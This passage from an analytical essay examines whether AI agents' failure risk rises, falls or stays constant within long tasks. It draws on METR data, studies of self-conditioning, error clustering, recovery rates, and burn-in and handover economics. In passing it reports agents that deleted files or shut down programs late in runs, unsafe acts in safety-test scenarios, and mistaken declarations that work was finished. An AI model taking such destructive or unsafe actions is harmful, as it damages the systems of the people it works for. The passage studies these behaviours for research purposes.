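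For the frontier models in the older release, the interval runs from −0.43 to 0.82, so it does not rule out a value of 0.57 or more, which would overturn their estimates. The comparison between batches therefore matters most for these models, and all five models pass it. However, the comparison would not reveal a fault that persists across batches, such as a broken software package that METR fixed only later.

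In both examples for rerun tasks, selection pushes 1/k up, towards a falling hazard, but other patterns of selection could push it down. Removing uninformative tasks is not a safe remedy. In one of Zhao's examples, dropping the tasks that every model or no model solves gives an estimate of 1.69 when the true value is 1.

Random errors in the recorded human times flatten both curves, which spreads them further apart horizontally, so these errors would hide a rising hazard rather than create a false one. Using Barry's estimates of the errors, Zhao found that correcting for them would lower the frontier models' median 1/k from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer release and from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older one.

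Zhao's correction may lower 1/k too much. If an expert estimates several tasks at "about four hours" and their true lengths scatter around four hours, the errors don't change 1/k. The correction would still lower it, because it doesn't distinguish these errors from the kind that do change 1/k.

The result for expert-timed tasks is a more serious problem for the argument that the hazard rises. Across all eligible models in the newer release, the median 1/k is 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only the expert-timed tasks and 0.98 with only those with estimated times. Zhao suggests that changes in the mix of tasks or errors in the times could be responsible, but has not established either.

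A changing mix of timed and estimated tasks could plausibly have this effect. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting at least eight hours, so estimated times are much more common among long tasks than short ones. Some tasks have only an estimate because nobody who tried them succeeded, according to Barry's note for METR. These tasks may well be harder for agents than timed tasks of the same recorded length. The combined curve would then fall more steeply than the curve for either group. On a steeper curve, the same drop from single to double success covers a shorter horizontal distance, so 1/k comes out too low.

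Using only timed tasks avoids that problem but removes most of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about strong agents. The zero out of ten could therefore reflect lost data as much as the absence of a rise. The older release is less affected because METR timed people on 6 of its 14 longest tasks. When Zhao uses only the timed tasks from that release, three of the five frontier models still have intervals below 1.

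All these estimates also assume that METR's formula correctly describes the success curve for single runs. Nguyen and Fithian showed that the formula misses the flat stretch of the curve for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. But for the strongest agents, their flexible curves are nearly the same as METR's, so this is more of a problem for the weaker models.

### Four or more successes in a row

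In *The reliability gap*, Zhao and Merlet Echavarría (2026) used METR's data to measure the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. On average, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in the older release and 2.39 times shorter in the newer one.

By these ratios, an agent with a four-hour horizon has a four-run horizon of about 1 hour 40 minutes. The frailty model with a constant hazard within each task would predict one hour, because four runs carry four times the risk of one. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, a success curve with β = 0.8 would imply only 30 minutes. Treating repeated runs as independent draws from the average success rate therefore makes agents look much less consistent than they are.

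In the frailty model, the ratio is 4^(1/k), so Merlet Echavarría's averages give 1/k values of about 0.61 and 0.63. These values are also evidence of a rising hazard, but they come from the same runs as Zhao's and are averaged over models of very different ability. Merlet Echavarría interprets the ratio as a gap in reliability and draws no conclusions about what happens within a task.

Agents are also consistent on tasks unlike METR's. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark in which each model attempts each of 507 business tasks 20 times.

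| Model | Single-run success | Tasks with 20 successes out of 20 | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | not given |
| Kimi-K3 | not given | 17.6% | 93.9% |

Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on 241 tasks and failed all 20 on another 106. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of them. About four-fifths of GPT-6 Astra's successes came from tasks on which it never failed. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on nearly every task but rarely every time, so a second attempt would help it far more often than it would help Opus 5.

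These results cannot provide a value for k because they are not broken down by task length. They do show that agreement between runs also occurs on tasks other than METR's, and that it varies greatly between models.

Other researchers have also concluded that repeated runs are necessary. Mahendrakar (2026), cited by Zhao, argues in *Three hazards under one horizon* that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. Mahendrakar finds that the choice between them barely affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast of high reliability, and recommends publishing how success rates vary from task to task. The documentation for HorizonKit, Ghosh's software for analysing agent reliability, also warns that a better-fitting curve cannot identify the hazard, whereas repeated runs or pooled data can.

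### Does the hazard rise within a task or only between tasks?

If 1/k really is below 1, the risk of failure grows more than proportionally with human time among tasks of equal frailty. To conclude that the hazard rises during a run, we also need the prefix assumption, which here means that the first hour of a two-hour task carries the same risk as a one-hour task of the same frailty.

With the prefix assumption, the estimates imply that the hazard rises very sharply. At GPT-5's k of 3.3 in the older release, the first half of a task would account for only about a tenth of its cumulative hazard. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing a particular two-hour task, it would have a 93% chance of getting through the first hour. If the task continued in the same way for four hours, its chance of completing it would be about 0.1%. At the newer release's k of 2.2, the corresponding chances are 86%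 and about 4%. Gradual wear-out is very unlikely to be this abrupt, which is a reason to consider other explanations.

One rival explanation is that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs for it. Suppose an agent has a constant 0.5% chance of ruining its work at each step, and needs 20 steps for a one-hour task but 80 for a two-hour one. It would succeed on 90% of the one-hour tasks and 67% of the two-hour ones. This corresponds to a k of 2 in human time, even though every step is equally risky.

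Failed attempts could lengthen runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If longer tasks cause disproportionately more failed attempts, the number of steps will grow faster than the time a human needs. Longer tasks could also contain harder steps rather than more steps.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found gives the rival explanation some support. Frontier models, with horizons above 100 minutes, reach their 50% point beyond this stretch, where difficulty rises again. Weaker models often reach theirs within it, where doubling human time adds little risk, so their 1/k should be higher. Zhao does find that 1/k tends to be higher for models with shorter horizons, but declines to interpret the pattern because it could also result from which tasks are informative about each model.

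Even if the prefix assumption holds, a rising hazard within each task need not mean that the agent deteriorates. Suppose an agent makes random fatal mistakes at a rate of 0.1 per hour of human time and also meets subtasks it can never do at a rate of 0.1 per hour. A single run of a task of t hours succeeds with probability e^(−0.2t). Two runs share the impossible subtasks but not the random mistakes, so both succeed with probability e^(−0.3t). The double-success rate at one hour therefore equals the single-run rate at an hour and a half, and 1/k is 0.58, close to the 0.57 for Claude Opus 4.6.

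For any one task in this example, the hazard stays at 0.1 per hour until the agent reaches an impossible subtask, where failure is certain. Zhao's method correctly detects this as a rising hazard. But the agent is as capable in the tenth hour as in the first, and an operator who doesn't know where the impossible subtasks are faces a constant total risk of 0.2 per hour. The 106 Thinkingbox tasks that Opus 5 failed 20 times out of 20 suggest that such obstacles are common.

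Repeating METR's existing tasks more times would give a more precise estimate of 1/k but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths, which would test the prefix assumption directly. Zhao also proposes planting errors in some of the runs to see whether agents recover from them.

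## Does the error rate change inside a single run?

METR's data show whether a run succeeded but not when it went wrong. Other researchers have studied errors within runs by using tasks where each step has a known right answer or by reading agents' logs.

### Slips and repairs

Suppose that an agent makes a slip at a fraction s of its steps and catches a fraction c of its slips in time to repair them. If every slip it misses ruins the run, the hazard per step is

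h = s × (1 − c)

If an agent slips on 1% of steps and catches 90% of its slips, the hazard is 0.1% per step and the half-life is about 693 steps. If it catches only half of them, the hazard rises to 0.5% per step and the half-life falls to about 138 steps.

The hazard is constant if the slip rate, s, and the share of slips the agent catches, c, are both constant. It rises if the agent slips more often as the run goes on or gets worse at catching slips, and it falls if the agent learns enough to slip less often or catch more of its slips. When an agent catches most of its slips, small changes in c have large effects on the hazard. A drop in c from 90% to 80% doubles the hazard, just as doubling the slip rate would.

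### A task with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured the slip rate on a simple task. Each model was given a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge, so it could fail only by carrying out known steps wrongly.

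Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did this without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. That requires an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn, so the rate must have risen well above its starting level.

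Sinha and colleagues also measured the rise in the error rate directly. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one early mistake did not make every later turn count as an error. Accuracy still fell over successive turns. Every run continued to the end, so the mix of easy and hard runs was the same at every turn. Frailty therefore cannot explain this change, though it can explain METR's success curves.

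The models were nearly perfect over many turns when they only looked up numbers or only added two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Their weakness seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

### Do earlier errors cause later ones?

Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

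Even with an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a string of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

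Much larger models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, so greater size had largely removed the effect of length over 100 turns. But they also became less accurate as the planted errors increased.

If a single wrong answer ruins the run, self-conditioning cannot affect the survival curve, because it begins only after the run has failed. In that case, only the drop in accuracy that occurs even with an error-free history raises the hazard, and the largest models barely showed that drop. Self-conditioning matters when an agent can make some mistakes without failing the task. A mistake that stays in the conversation may then make the next one more likely, even if the agent has repaired the damage.

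Some models are trained to reason at length before answering, which developers call thinking. In Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the training rewards succeeding at the task rather than producing a likely continuation of the text, and the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

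Simpler remedies worked less well. Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step, without special training, still became less accurate as errors accumulated. Telling the Gemma models to recheck their previous total at every turn helped at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once, and accuracy collapsed. The same instruction hardly helped the Qwen3 thinking models, partly because they made mistakes while rechecking.

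Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate was constant, which can't be checked with only one length per model, it was about 0.01% per number for GPT-5 and 0.19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the planted-error test of thinking covered only one model family, so it is unclear how far the result extends to newer models or to real work, where an agent can't ignore what it has already done. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating or building on its earlier mistakes. They acknowledge that deciding which steps in such runs are wrong is a matter of judgement.

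### Do errors cluster in real work?

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied runs by a somewhat newer mix of agents, built on Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. Using labels that marked each step as correct or wrong, they calculated how often a wrong step followed a correct step and how often one followed another wrong step. Computer use here means working at a command line.

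| Previous step | Next step wrong, software engineering | Next step wrong, computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 40.4% | 58.1% |

A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after an error as after a correct step. This looks like self-conditioning, but nobody inserted these errors deliberately, so differences between runs could produce part of the pattern. Suppose 95% of runs have a 2% error rate at every step, the other 5% have a 45% error rate, and no step affects the next. The pooled runs would have an error rate of about 3% after a correct step and 25% after a wrong one.

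The error rate may level off even if each wrong step does make the next one more likely to be wrong. If the risk depends only on the previous step, the software engineering figures imply an error rate that starts at 3.0%, reaches about 4.8% within five steps and then stays there. For the rate to keep rising, errors must accumulate, as they do in a conversation that preserves all of them.

If a single error is fatal, clustering the errors makes success fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Take ten steps with a 5% error rate each. If the errors are independent, 60% of runs have none, but if they always occur together, 95% of runs have none. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that agents' reliability falls faster with task duration than independent errors would predict, and infers that errors must be positively correlated. But when one error is fatal, a faster fall requires an error rate that rises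 during the run or is higher throughout on longer tasks.

Rahman and colleagues also had AI judges classify each mistake as fresh or as a consequence of an earlier one. The fresh share fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. This drop doesn't show whether fresh mistakes became rarer, because the total number of mistakes may also have changed.

### Why long outputs fail so abruptly

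Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models on repetitive tasks without tools. The models replaced each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, added long numbers, or multiplied strings of symbols used in quantum physics. An answer counted as correct only if every part was right.

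A constant error rate fitted none of the 19 curves. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then collapsed, at a characteristic length that ranged from 7 to 344 items. One formula that Hou and colleagues fitted is

success = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

where N is the number of items, β₀ is the basic error rate and α measures how much the rate grows with each extra item. At α = 1, this is the half-life model. The fitted values of α were only 1.003 to 1.10, but they compound. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.03, a model gets 81% of 50-item strings right. A constant error rate would then give 65% at 100 items, whereas this formula gives 15%.

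A Weibull model fitted best on 14 of the 19 success curves, with a shape parameter above 1, which means the hazard rises. Differences between problems cannot explain these steep falls, because averaging over unequal problems can only flatten a success curve.

Hou and colleagues compared outputs of different lengths, not positions within one output, so their curves depend on the prefix assumption, as METR's do. The comparison can't show whether errors become more frequent towards the end of a string or long strings are harder from their first letter. A model may already be less accurate on the tenth letter of a 300-letter string than on the tenth letter of a 30-letter one.

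The same applies to *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), in which models had to follow arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Average accuracy was about 43 percentage points lower on the longest procedures than on the shortest. Models almost never produced the right answer after first giving a wrong one, so later corrections offset few of their errors.

An experiment with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle suggests that length alone need not raise the error rate. The player moves a stack of disks between pegs, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that the error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks grew. The researchers estimated this rate by asking for moves separately, so the models never saw a long record of their own moves. Together with the planted-error tests, this suggests that the accumulated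 history, rather than the number of steps, is a source of rising error rates.

### When do agents first go wrong?

Studies of failed agent runs usually find that the trouble began early. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on 89 command-line tasks by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Labels marked the decisive error (the one that led to the failure) and the point after which the agent never recovered. An AI model drafted the labels, and two people checked every run.

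| Event | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Point of no return | about 12 |
| First visible sign of failure | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent continued as if the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work. Someone recording visible failures would count this as a late failure, although the decisive error was among the agent's first actions. Such delays can make a falling or constant hazard look like wear-out.

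*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a similar pattern in 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In the runs where position could be compared, the fault that led to failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through. An AI model labelled the faults, and in 88 runs where people had separately marked a decisive step, it chose the same step 40 times, an earlier one 37 times and a later one 11 times. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tests agents in scenarios with safety risks. In 93 of 170 unsafe runs, the first unsafe act came within the agent's first two turns.

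These figures do not establish a falling hazard, although they resemble infant mortality. Studies of failed runs leave out the successful ones, which also passed through those early steps. A constant hazard also produces more first failures early than late, because fewer runs reach the later steps without a failure.

We can estimate how early the errors should come. In the data of Zhao, Li and colleagues, 66% of runs failed. For the table, we assume that every run would be equally long if nothing went wrong, and that the hazard per step follows a Weibull curve that gives this overall failure rate.

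| Shape of the hazard per step | Median position of the decisive error | Normal run length that would put it at step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (falls) | 19% of the way through | 37 steps |
| 1 (constant) | 37% | 19 steps |
| 2.2 (rises) | 64% | 11 steps |

The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, which falls between the table's first two rows and would suggest a mildly falling hazard, but many of these runs were long because they had failed. Only 18% ended soon after the point of no return, and agents that kept repairing the wrong problem typically continued for another 21 steps. If the runs would have taken about 19 steps without failing, the hazard was constant. Pooling easy and hard tasks also makes errors appear to happen earlier.

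These figures fit less well with a steep rise in the error rate. Repeated runs gave GPT-5 a shape parameter k of 2.2, with task length measured by how long humans take. If the same shape applied to steps, normal runs would have to last only 11 steps, and failure would have to lengthen them to 27. The calculation is rough and covers mostly weaker models, but it is some evidence against the idea that agents start out reliable and become more error-prone as the run goes on.

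### Same agent, same task, different outcome

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compared runs of the same task and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In the data Lee used, 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, with tools such as email, calendars and spreadsheets. In 515 cases, a model both succeeded and failed at the same task. Since the model and task were the same, only chance differences during the run could explain the different outcomes.

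For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, and measured how closely each run kept to that list. Halfway through, successful and failed runs were indistinguishable. A gap appeared at the three-quarter mark and was clearest at the end. The first tool an agent chose did not predict whether it would succeed. Using an unlisted tool raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next tool would also be unlisted.

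Lee concludes that agents drift away from the usual path gradually rather than failing because of one early mistake. This does not show that the hazard rises. The gap would still grow if runs left the path at a constant rate, because few would have left by the quarter mark and many more by the end. The measure can also miss early errors, such as using the right tool to email the wrong person. And some runs may have tried unusual tools because they were already failing.

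The results may also differ because the studies covered different tasks. Lee excluded the 65% of cases in which a model failed all three times, where a missing skill or a false assumption is likely to stop the agent every time. Zhao, Li and colleagues included all failures. Errors could therefore tend to come early on tasks an agent cannot do and be spread more evenly over the run on tasks it can do.

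### How often do agents recover?

Agents can make a mistake and still complete a run successfully. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. When these are combined with the failed runs, about 27% of all runs with an error succeeded. Rahman and colleagues found that 30.5% of runs succeeded after a first mistake. The two results are not independent, because both studies relied heavily on the same command-line benchmark, Terminal-Bench.

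The overall figure combines very different results for different kinds of work. Rahman and colleagues found that software engineering agents still solved the task in 72% of runs with a mistake, while computer-use agents did so in only 19%. Yet when reasoning, the software engineering agents overlooked the mistake 76% of the time, whereas the computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software engineering, a failing test exposes the error and a passing test confirms the repair.

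If we use these rates for c and assume both agents make a mistake at 1% of steps, the half-life is about 247 steps for the software engineering agent and 85 for the computer-use agent. These half-lives are only illustrative, because the rates describe whole runs, which may contain several mistakes, and the tasks differ in difficulty. Rahman and colleagues call their recovery results directional.

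Agents often fail to use the evidence they have. In 68 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the log contradicted the agent's mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on this evidence. Zhao, Li and colleagues found visible error signals in about the same share of failed and successful runs, 72% and 74%, but agents responded to at least one signal in only 37% of the failed runs, compared with 92% of the successful ones.

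*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports that no response fully removed the error in any of its 95 runs. This is less bad than it sounds, because the study recorded the fault whose effects reached the final failure, and a fault an agent had fully repaired was unlikely to be counted.

When agents recover from an error, they usually do so quickly. In the successful runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues studied, recovery took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts lasted a median of 12. After a decisive error, agents had a median of one step before the point of no return, although 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

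### An experiment with all three patterns

The clearest hazard curves come from an experiment in which agents could fail only by giving up. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children choose between one treat now and two later. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or end the run by eating its marshmallow. An agent that waited to the end received two.

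In 84,540 runs, eight models gave in at the first step 6.2% of the time and at some point in the run 17.6% of the time. After the first step, the hazard averaged about 0.7% per step, roughly a ninth of its initial level. The reported median length of about 17 steps for runs in which the model gave in conflicts with the other figures. All runs averaged 16.5 steps and 82% went to the end, so the runs in which the model gave in can have averaged only about five steps.

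The models differed in when they gave in:

| Pattern | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nearly flat | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku |
| Early spike | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-OSS-20B |
| Early peak and late rise | Llama 3.1 8B, Devstral Small |

The last pattern is a bathtub curve. But the groups are loosely defined, and the paper places Qwen3-235B in the nearly flat group in one passage and in the early-spike group in another.

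Much of the early spike came from the instructions. The researchers told some agents to act as a child, an adult or an older person, and some to crave marshmallows. The odds of giving in at any step were 8.65 times as high for a "child" as for an "adult". When the researchers removed these roles, the spike shrank and nearly every run lasted to the end. The pooled curve also mixes agents with very different instructions, and this mixing alone could make its hazard fall.

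The late rise is weak evidence of wear-out. Agents that gave in during the last six steps cited fatigue or boredom in about 20% of cases, but Bogdanov and colleagues think the agents were probably reproducing the way people talk about waiting rather than becoming depleted. Giving in was also a choice rather than a mistake on a difficult task, and the models were small or have since been surpassed by newer ones. The experiment shows that all three patterns can occur in language models, but not which one is typical of agents doing useful work.

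### Which causes fit which pattern?

Several causes of failure can act in the same run. The table matches the main ones to the pattern each would produce.

| Cause | Likely hazard | Evidence from inside runs |
|---|---|---|
| False assumptions, neglected instructions, missing access or software | High early, then falling | The largest group of decisive errors |
| Independent slips | Constant | Stable error rate when models make puzzle moves separately |
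| Subtasks the agent cannot do | Depends on where they occur | Missing knowledge behind 24% of decisive errors |
| A long history containing the agent's own errors | Rising | Planted-error tests |
| Full context window or forgotten facts | Rising late | Reports from very long runs |
| Checking and finishing the work | Jump near the end | Late mistakes in agents' logs |

The evidence is strongest for the causes in the first row. Zhao, Li and colleagues traced 31% of decisive errors to false assumptions, 15% to neglected instructions and 9% to obstacles in the environment. In one run, an agent found that sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, was not installed. It assumed that it therefore lacked permission to create the folder it needed, and created the folder in the wrong place. An agent can make such an assumption at any step, but it has the least information at the start. Rahman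 and colleagues found that setup mistakes, such as assuming that a tool was installed, clustered early.

Teams of agents also face an early risk that the managing agent will pass on the wrong task. In 10 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the agents doing the work received a garbled or different version of the task and never saw the real question.

Evidence for the late causes comes mostly from individual cases. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, runs can exceed 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, every model tested on Vending-Bench had runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs. Many came late, when an agent deleted files or shut down programs to free up resources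 as its context filled. Neither finding includes a failure rate per step, so both could reflect the number of steps in a long run rather than a growing risk at each step.

The error rate can also rise late in a run because the final steps are hard, rather than because errors have accumulated. Rahman and colleagues found that the last steps contained many mistakes in checking the work or declaring it finished. Agents mostly do these tasks at the end, so a fresh agent might make the same mistakes. Removing the accumulated history would reduce errors caused by self-conditioning, but not those caused by a hard final step.

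Recovery could strengthen or cancel any of these patterns. If the slip rate doubled from 1% to 2% during a run while the share caught rose from 90% to 95%, the hazard would stay at 0.1%. An agent might catch more slips later because it knows the system better and has tests to run, or fewer because its mistaken beliefs have become harder to question. The recovery rates from Rahman and colleagues and from Zhao, Li and colleagues are averages over whole runs, so they cannot show whether agents catch more or fewer slips as a run goes on.

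## When would early screening of agents work?

An operator could burn in agents much as manufacturers burn in new parts, by giving each one trial work and saving the important jobs for those that get through it. If the hazard falls over time, the survivors should do better than new agents, though only some causes of a falling hazard leave the operator with a better agent for the next job.

### What a burn-in achieves

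By the earlier formula, a unit that survives a burn-in of length b completes a mission of length m with probability

S(b + m) / S(b)

Take units with a median life of 10 hours, a two-hour burn-in and a two-hour mission. The table uses Weibull curves of three shapes.

| Shape k | Mission success without burn-in | Units lost in burn-in | Mission success after burn-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (hazard falls) | 77% | 23% | 87% |
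| 1 (constant) | 87% | 13% | 87% |
| 2 (rises) | 97% | 3% | 92% |

At k = 0.6, the burn-in cuts the risk of a failed mission from 23% to 13%. At k = 1, it destroys 13% of the units for no benefit. At k = 2, it uses up the two safest hours of each unit's life, and the risk rises from 3% to 8%.

Even when the hazard falls, a burn-in does not increase the number of successful missions from a given number of units. Of 100 new units with k = 0.6, 77 would complete the mission without a burn-in. With one, 77 would survive to start the mission and 67 would complete it. A burn-in is therefore worthwhile only if a failed mission is much worse than a failed test.

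If each unit costs u, each hour of burn-in costs r and a failed mission costs F, the average cost per mission is

[u + r × (average hours on test)] / S(b) + F × [1 − S(b + m)/S(b)]

The first part is divided by S(b) because the manufacturer has to start 1/S(b) units, on average, to get one survivor. This part always grows as the burn-in gets longer. The second part shrinks only if the hazard falls, so with a constant or rising hazard the best burn-in time is zero.

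Suppose a unit costs $10, an hour of testing costs $1 and a failed mission costs $100. At k = 0.6, the best burn-in lasts about an hour and a half and lowers the cost per mission from $33.20 to $27.80. The same burn-in would raise the cost from $22.90 to $25.60 at k = 1, and from $12.70 to $18.40 at k = 2. If a failed mission cost only $10, no burn-in would save money, even at k = 0.6.

A manufacturer could choose the burn-in that minimizes cost, gives the longest average remaining life, or gives the highest chance of completing a particular mission. *Burn-In* (Block and Savits, 1997) surveys research on such criteria, mixed populations, and whether to burn in single components or whole systems.

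These calculations assume that the test reveals every failure. A dead chip is easy to recognise, but an agent that has gone wrong often carries on, as GPT-5 did for about 20 steps in the earlier website example. Suppose a two-hour test at k = 0.6 catches only half of the failures, and the runs that pass continue with the mission. Some of them have already failed without anyone noticing, so only 76% succeed, slightly fewer than with no burn-in.

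### What is the unit?

A chip can have a flaw that others from the same production line lack. Copies of a language model can't differ in this way because they all have exactly the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. If one copy fails where another succeeds, something other than the weights must differ.

| What differs | What screening would remove | How long the benefit lasts |
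|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Nothing | No benefit |
| Configuration (instructions, tools, settings) | Poor configurations | Until someone changes the configuration |
| Environment (software, access rights) | Faulty environments | As long as the agent works there |
| Task | Hard tasks | Until the task ends |
| Sampled run | Runs with an unlucky start | Until the run ends |

The last row exists because models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same task can take different paths.

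In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs in which agents tried to fix reported software problems, using three models and two agent programs in four combinations. Differences between tasks accounted for 71–82% of the variation in outcomes, depending on the combination. The remaining 18–29% was variation between runs of the same task, which is the most that screening individual runs could address.

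The agent program also affected the success rate. The same Qwen3.5 model attempted 7,102 tasks with both programs and solved 47% with SWE-agent and 33% with OpenHands. Tasks that were hard with one program also tended to be hard with the other. An operator who tried both programs and kept the better one would gain 14 percentage points over OpenHands, and the gain would carry over to later tasks of the same kind. This is a form of screening, but it needs only one trial per configuration because the result applies to every copy.

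Screening the environment is also worthwhile and usually takes fewer resources than a burn-in. An operator can check directly for many obstacles, such as missing software, without waiting for an agent to encounter them.

Copies of an agent can become different units if they keep notes or memories between tasks. One copy may record a useful shortcut while another records a false belief about the system, and each will carry what it recorded into later work. A trial could then remove the copies with bad memories. Operators could also delete the bad memories and keep the copies, which is not an option with a flawed chip.

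### Weak agents or hard tasks?

Burn-in can work even if it makes no unit sturdier. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) notes that in a mix of strong and weak drives, the weak ones tend to fail first. Burn-in can therefore remove weak drives before shipping, and the strong drives stay strong once they are in customers' computers.

Whether the same is true of agents depends on what is mixed. In the earlier example, half the cases have a hazard of 0.1 per hour and half have a hazard of 1. If these are two configurations, one good and one poor, and nobody knows which agent has which, a new agent has a 64% chance of completing a one-hour job. After a two-hour burn-in, 48% of the agents are left, and 86% of those have the good configuration. A surviving agent has an 83% chance of completing the next one-hour job.

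Now suppose that all the agents are identical but half of them happened to get easy tasks. Again 48% survive the burn-in, but now 86% of the survivors are agents that were given easy tasks. If the next job is as likely to be hard as easy, the survivors and the agents that failed both have a 64% chance of success.

An operator who promotes the agents with the best records could therefore be rewarding those that happened to get easier tasks. Giving every agent the same trial tasks avoids this. If that is impractical, the operator can randomly allocate a new batch of tasks to both the survivors and the agents that failed. If the survivors do no better than the others on the new batch, the first trial's results reflected differences between the tasks rather than between the agents.

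Most of the variation in Srinivasan and colleagues' data is between tasks, so the second reading of the example is probably closer to the truth when all the agents use the same model and configuration. The first reading becomes more plausible when an operator is choosing between different models, programs or sets of instructions.

### Does a fresh agent start at a disadvantage?

The same confusion affects decisions about handing a task over to another agent. Ord compares a falling hazard to the Lindy effect, the idea that things that have lasted a long time will probably last longer still. If that is true of an agent partway through a task, replacing it looks like a mistake, because the new agent starts at the high initial hazard.

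Splitting a long task among fresh agents appears to greatly reduce the chance of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a κ of 0.6 has a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour task. If four fresh agents each do a 40-hour part, each has a 50% chance of success, and the chance that all four succeed is only 6%. By this argument, splitting a long task is always worse than leaving it to one agent.

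The argument fails if the fall in the hazard comes from differences between tasks. Zhao showed that a κ of 0.6 is compatible with a constant hazard on every task. In that case, a fresh agent would face the same hazard as the agent it replaces, and the four agents together would also have a 20% chance of success. The figure of 6% is too low because it treats each quarter of the task as a new task drawn at random, when quarters of the same task tend to be similar in difficulty.

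In the example with two kinds of task, someone making the same mistake would predict a 40% chance of completing a two-hour task with a handover after the first hour. The true chance is 48%, with or without the handover.

Even if the hazard changes during a task, the effect of handing over to a fresh agent depends on why it changes. An agent may become more reliable because it has learned about the system, or less reliable because its history has filled with mistakes. In both cases, a handover resets the hazard. But if the hazard changes because some parts of the task are harder than others, the fresh agent faces the same hard parts. The table compares these cases for an eight-hour task, with a median life of 10 hours and a handover after four hours.

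| Hazard within the task | One agent throughout | Handover, if the hazard depends on the agent's time on the job | Handover, if it depends on the position in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Rises (k = 2) | 64% | 80% | 64% |

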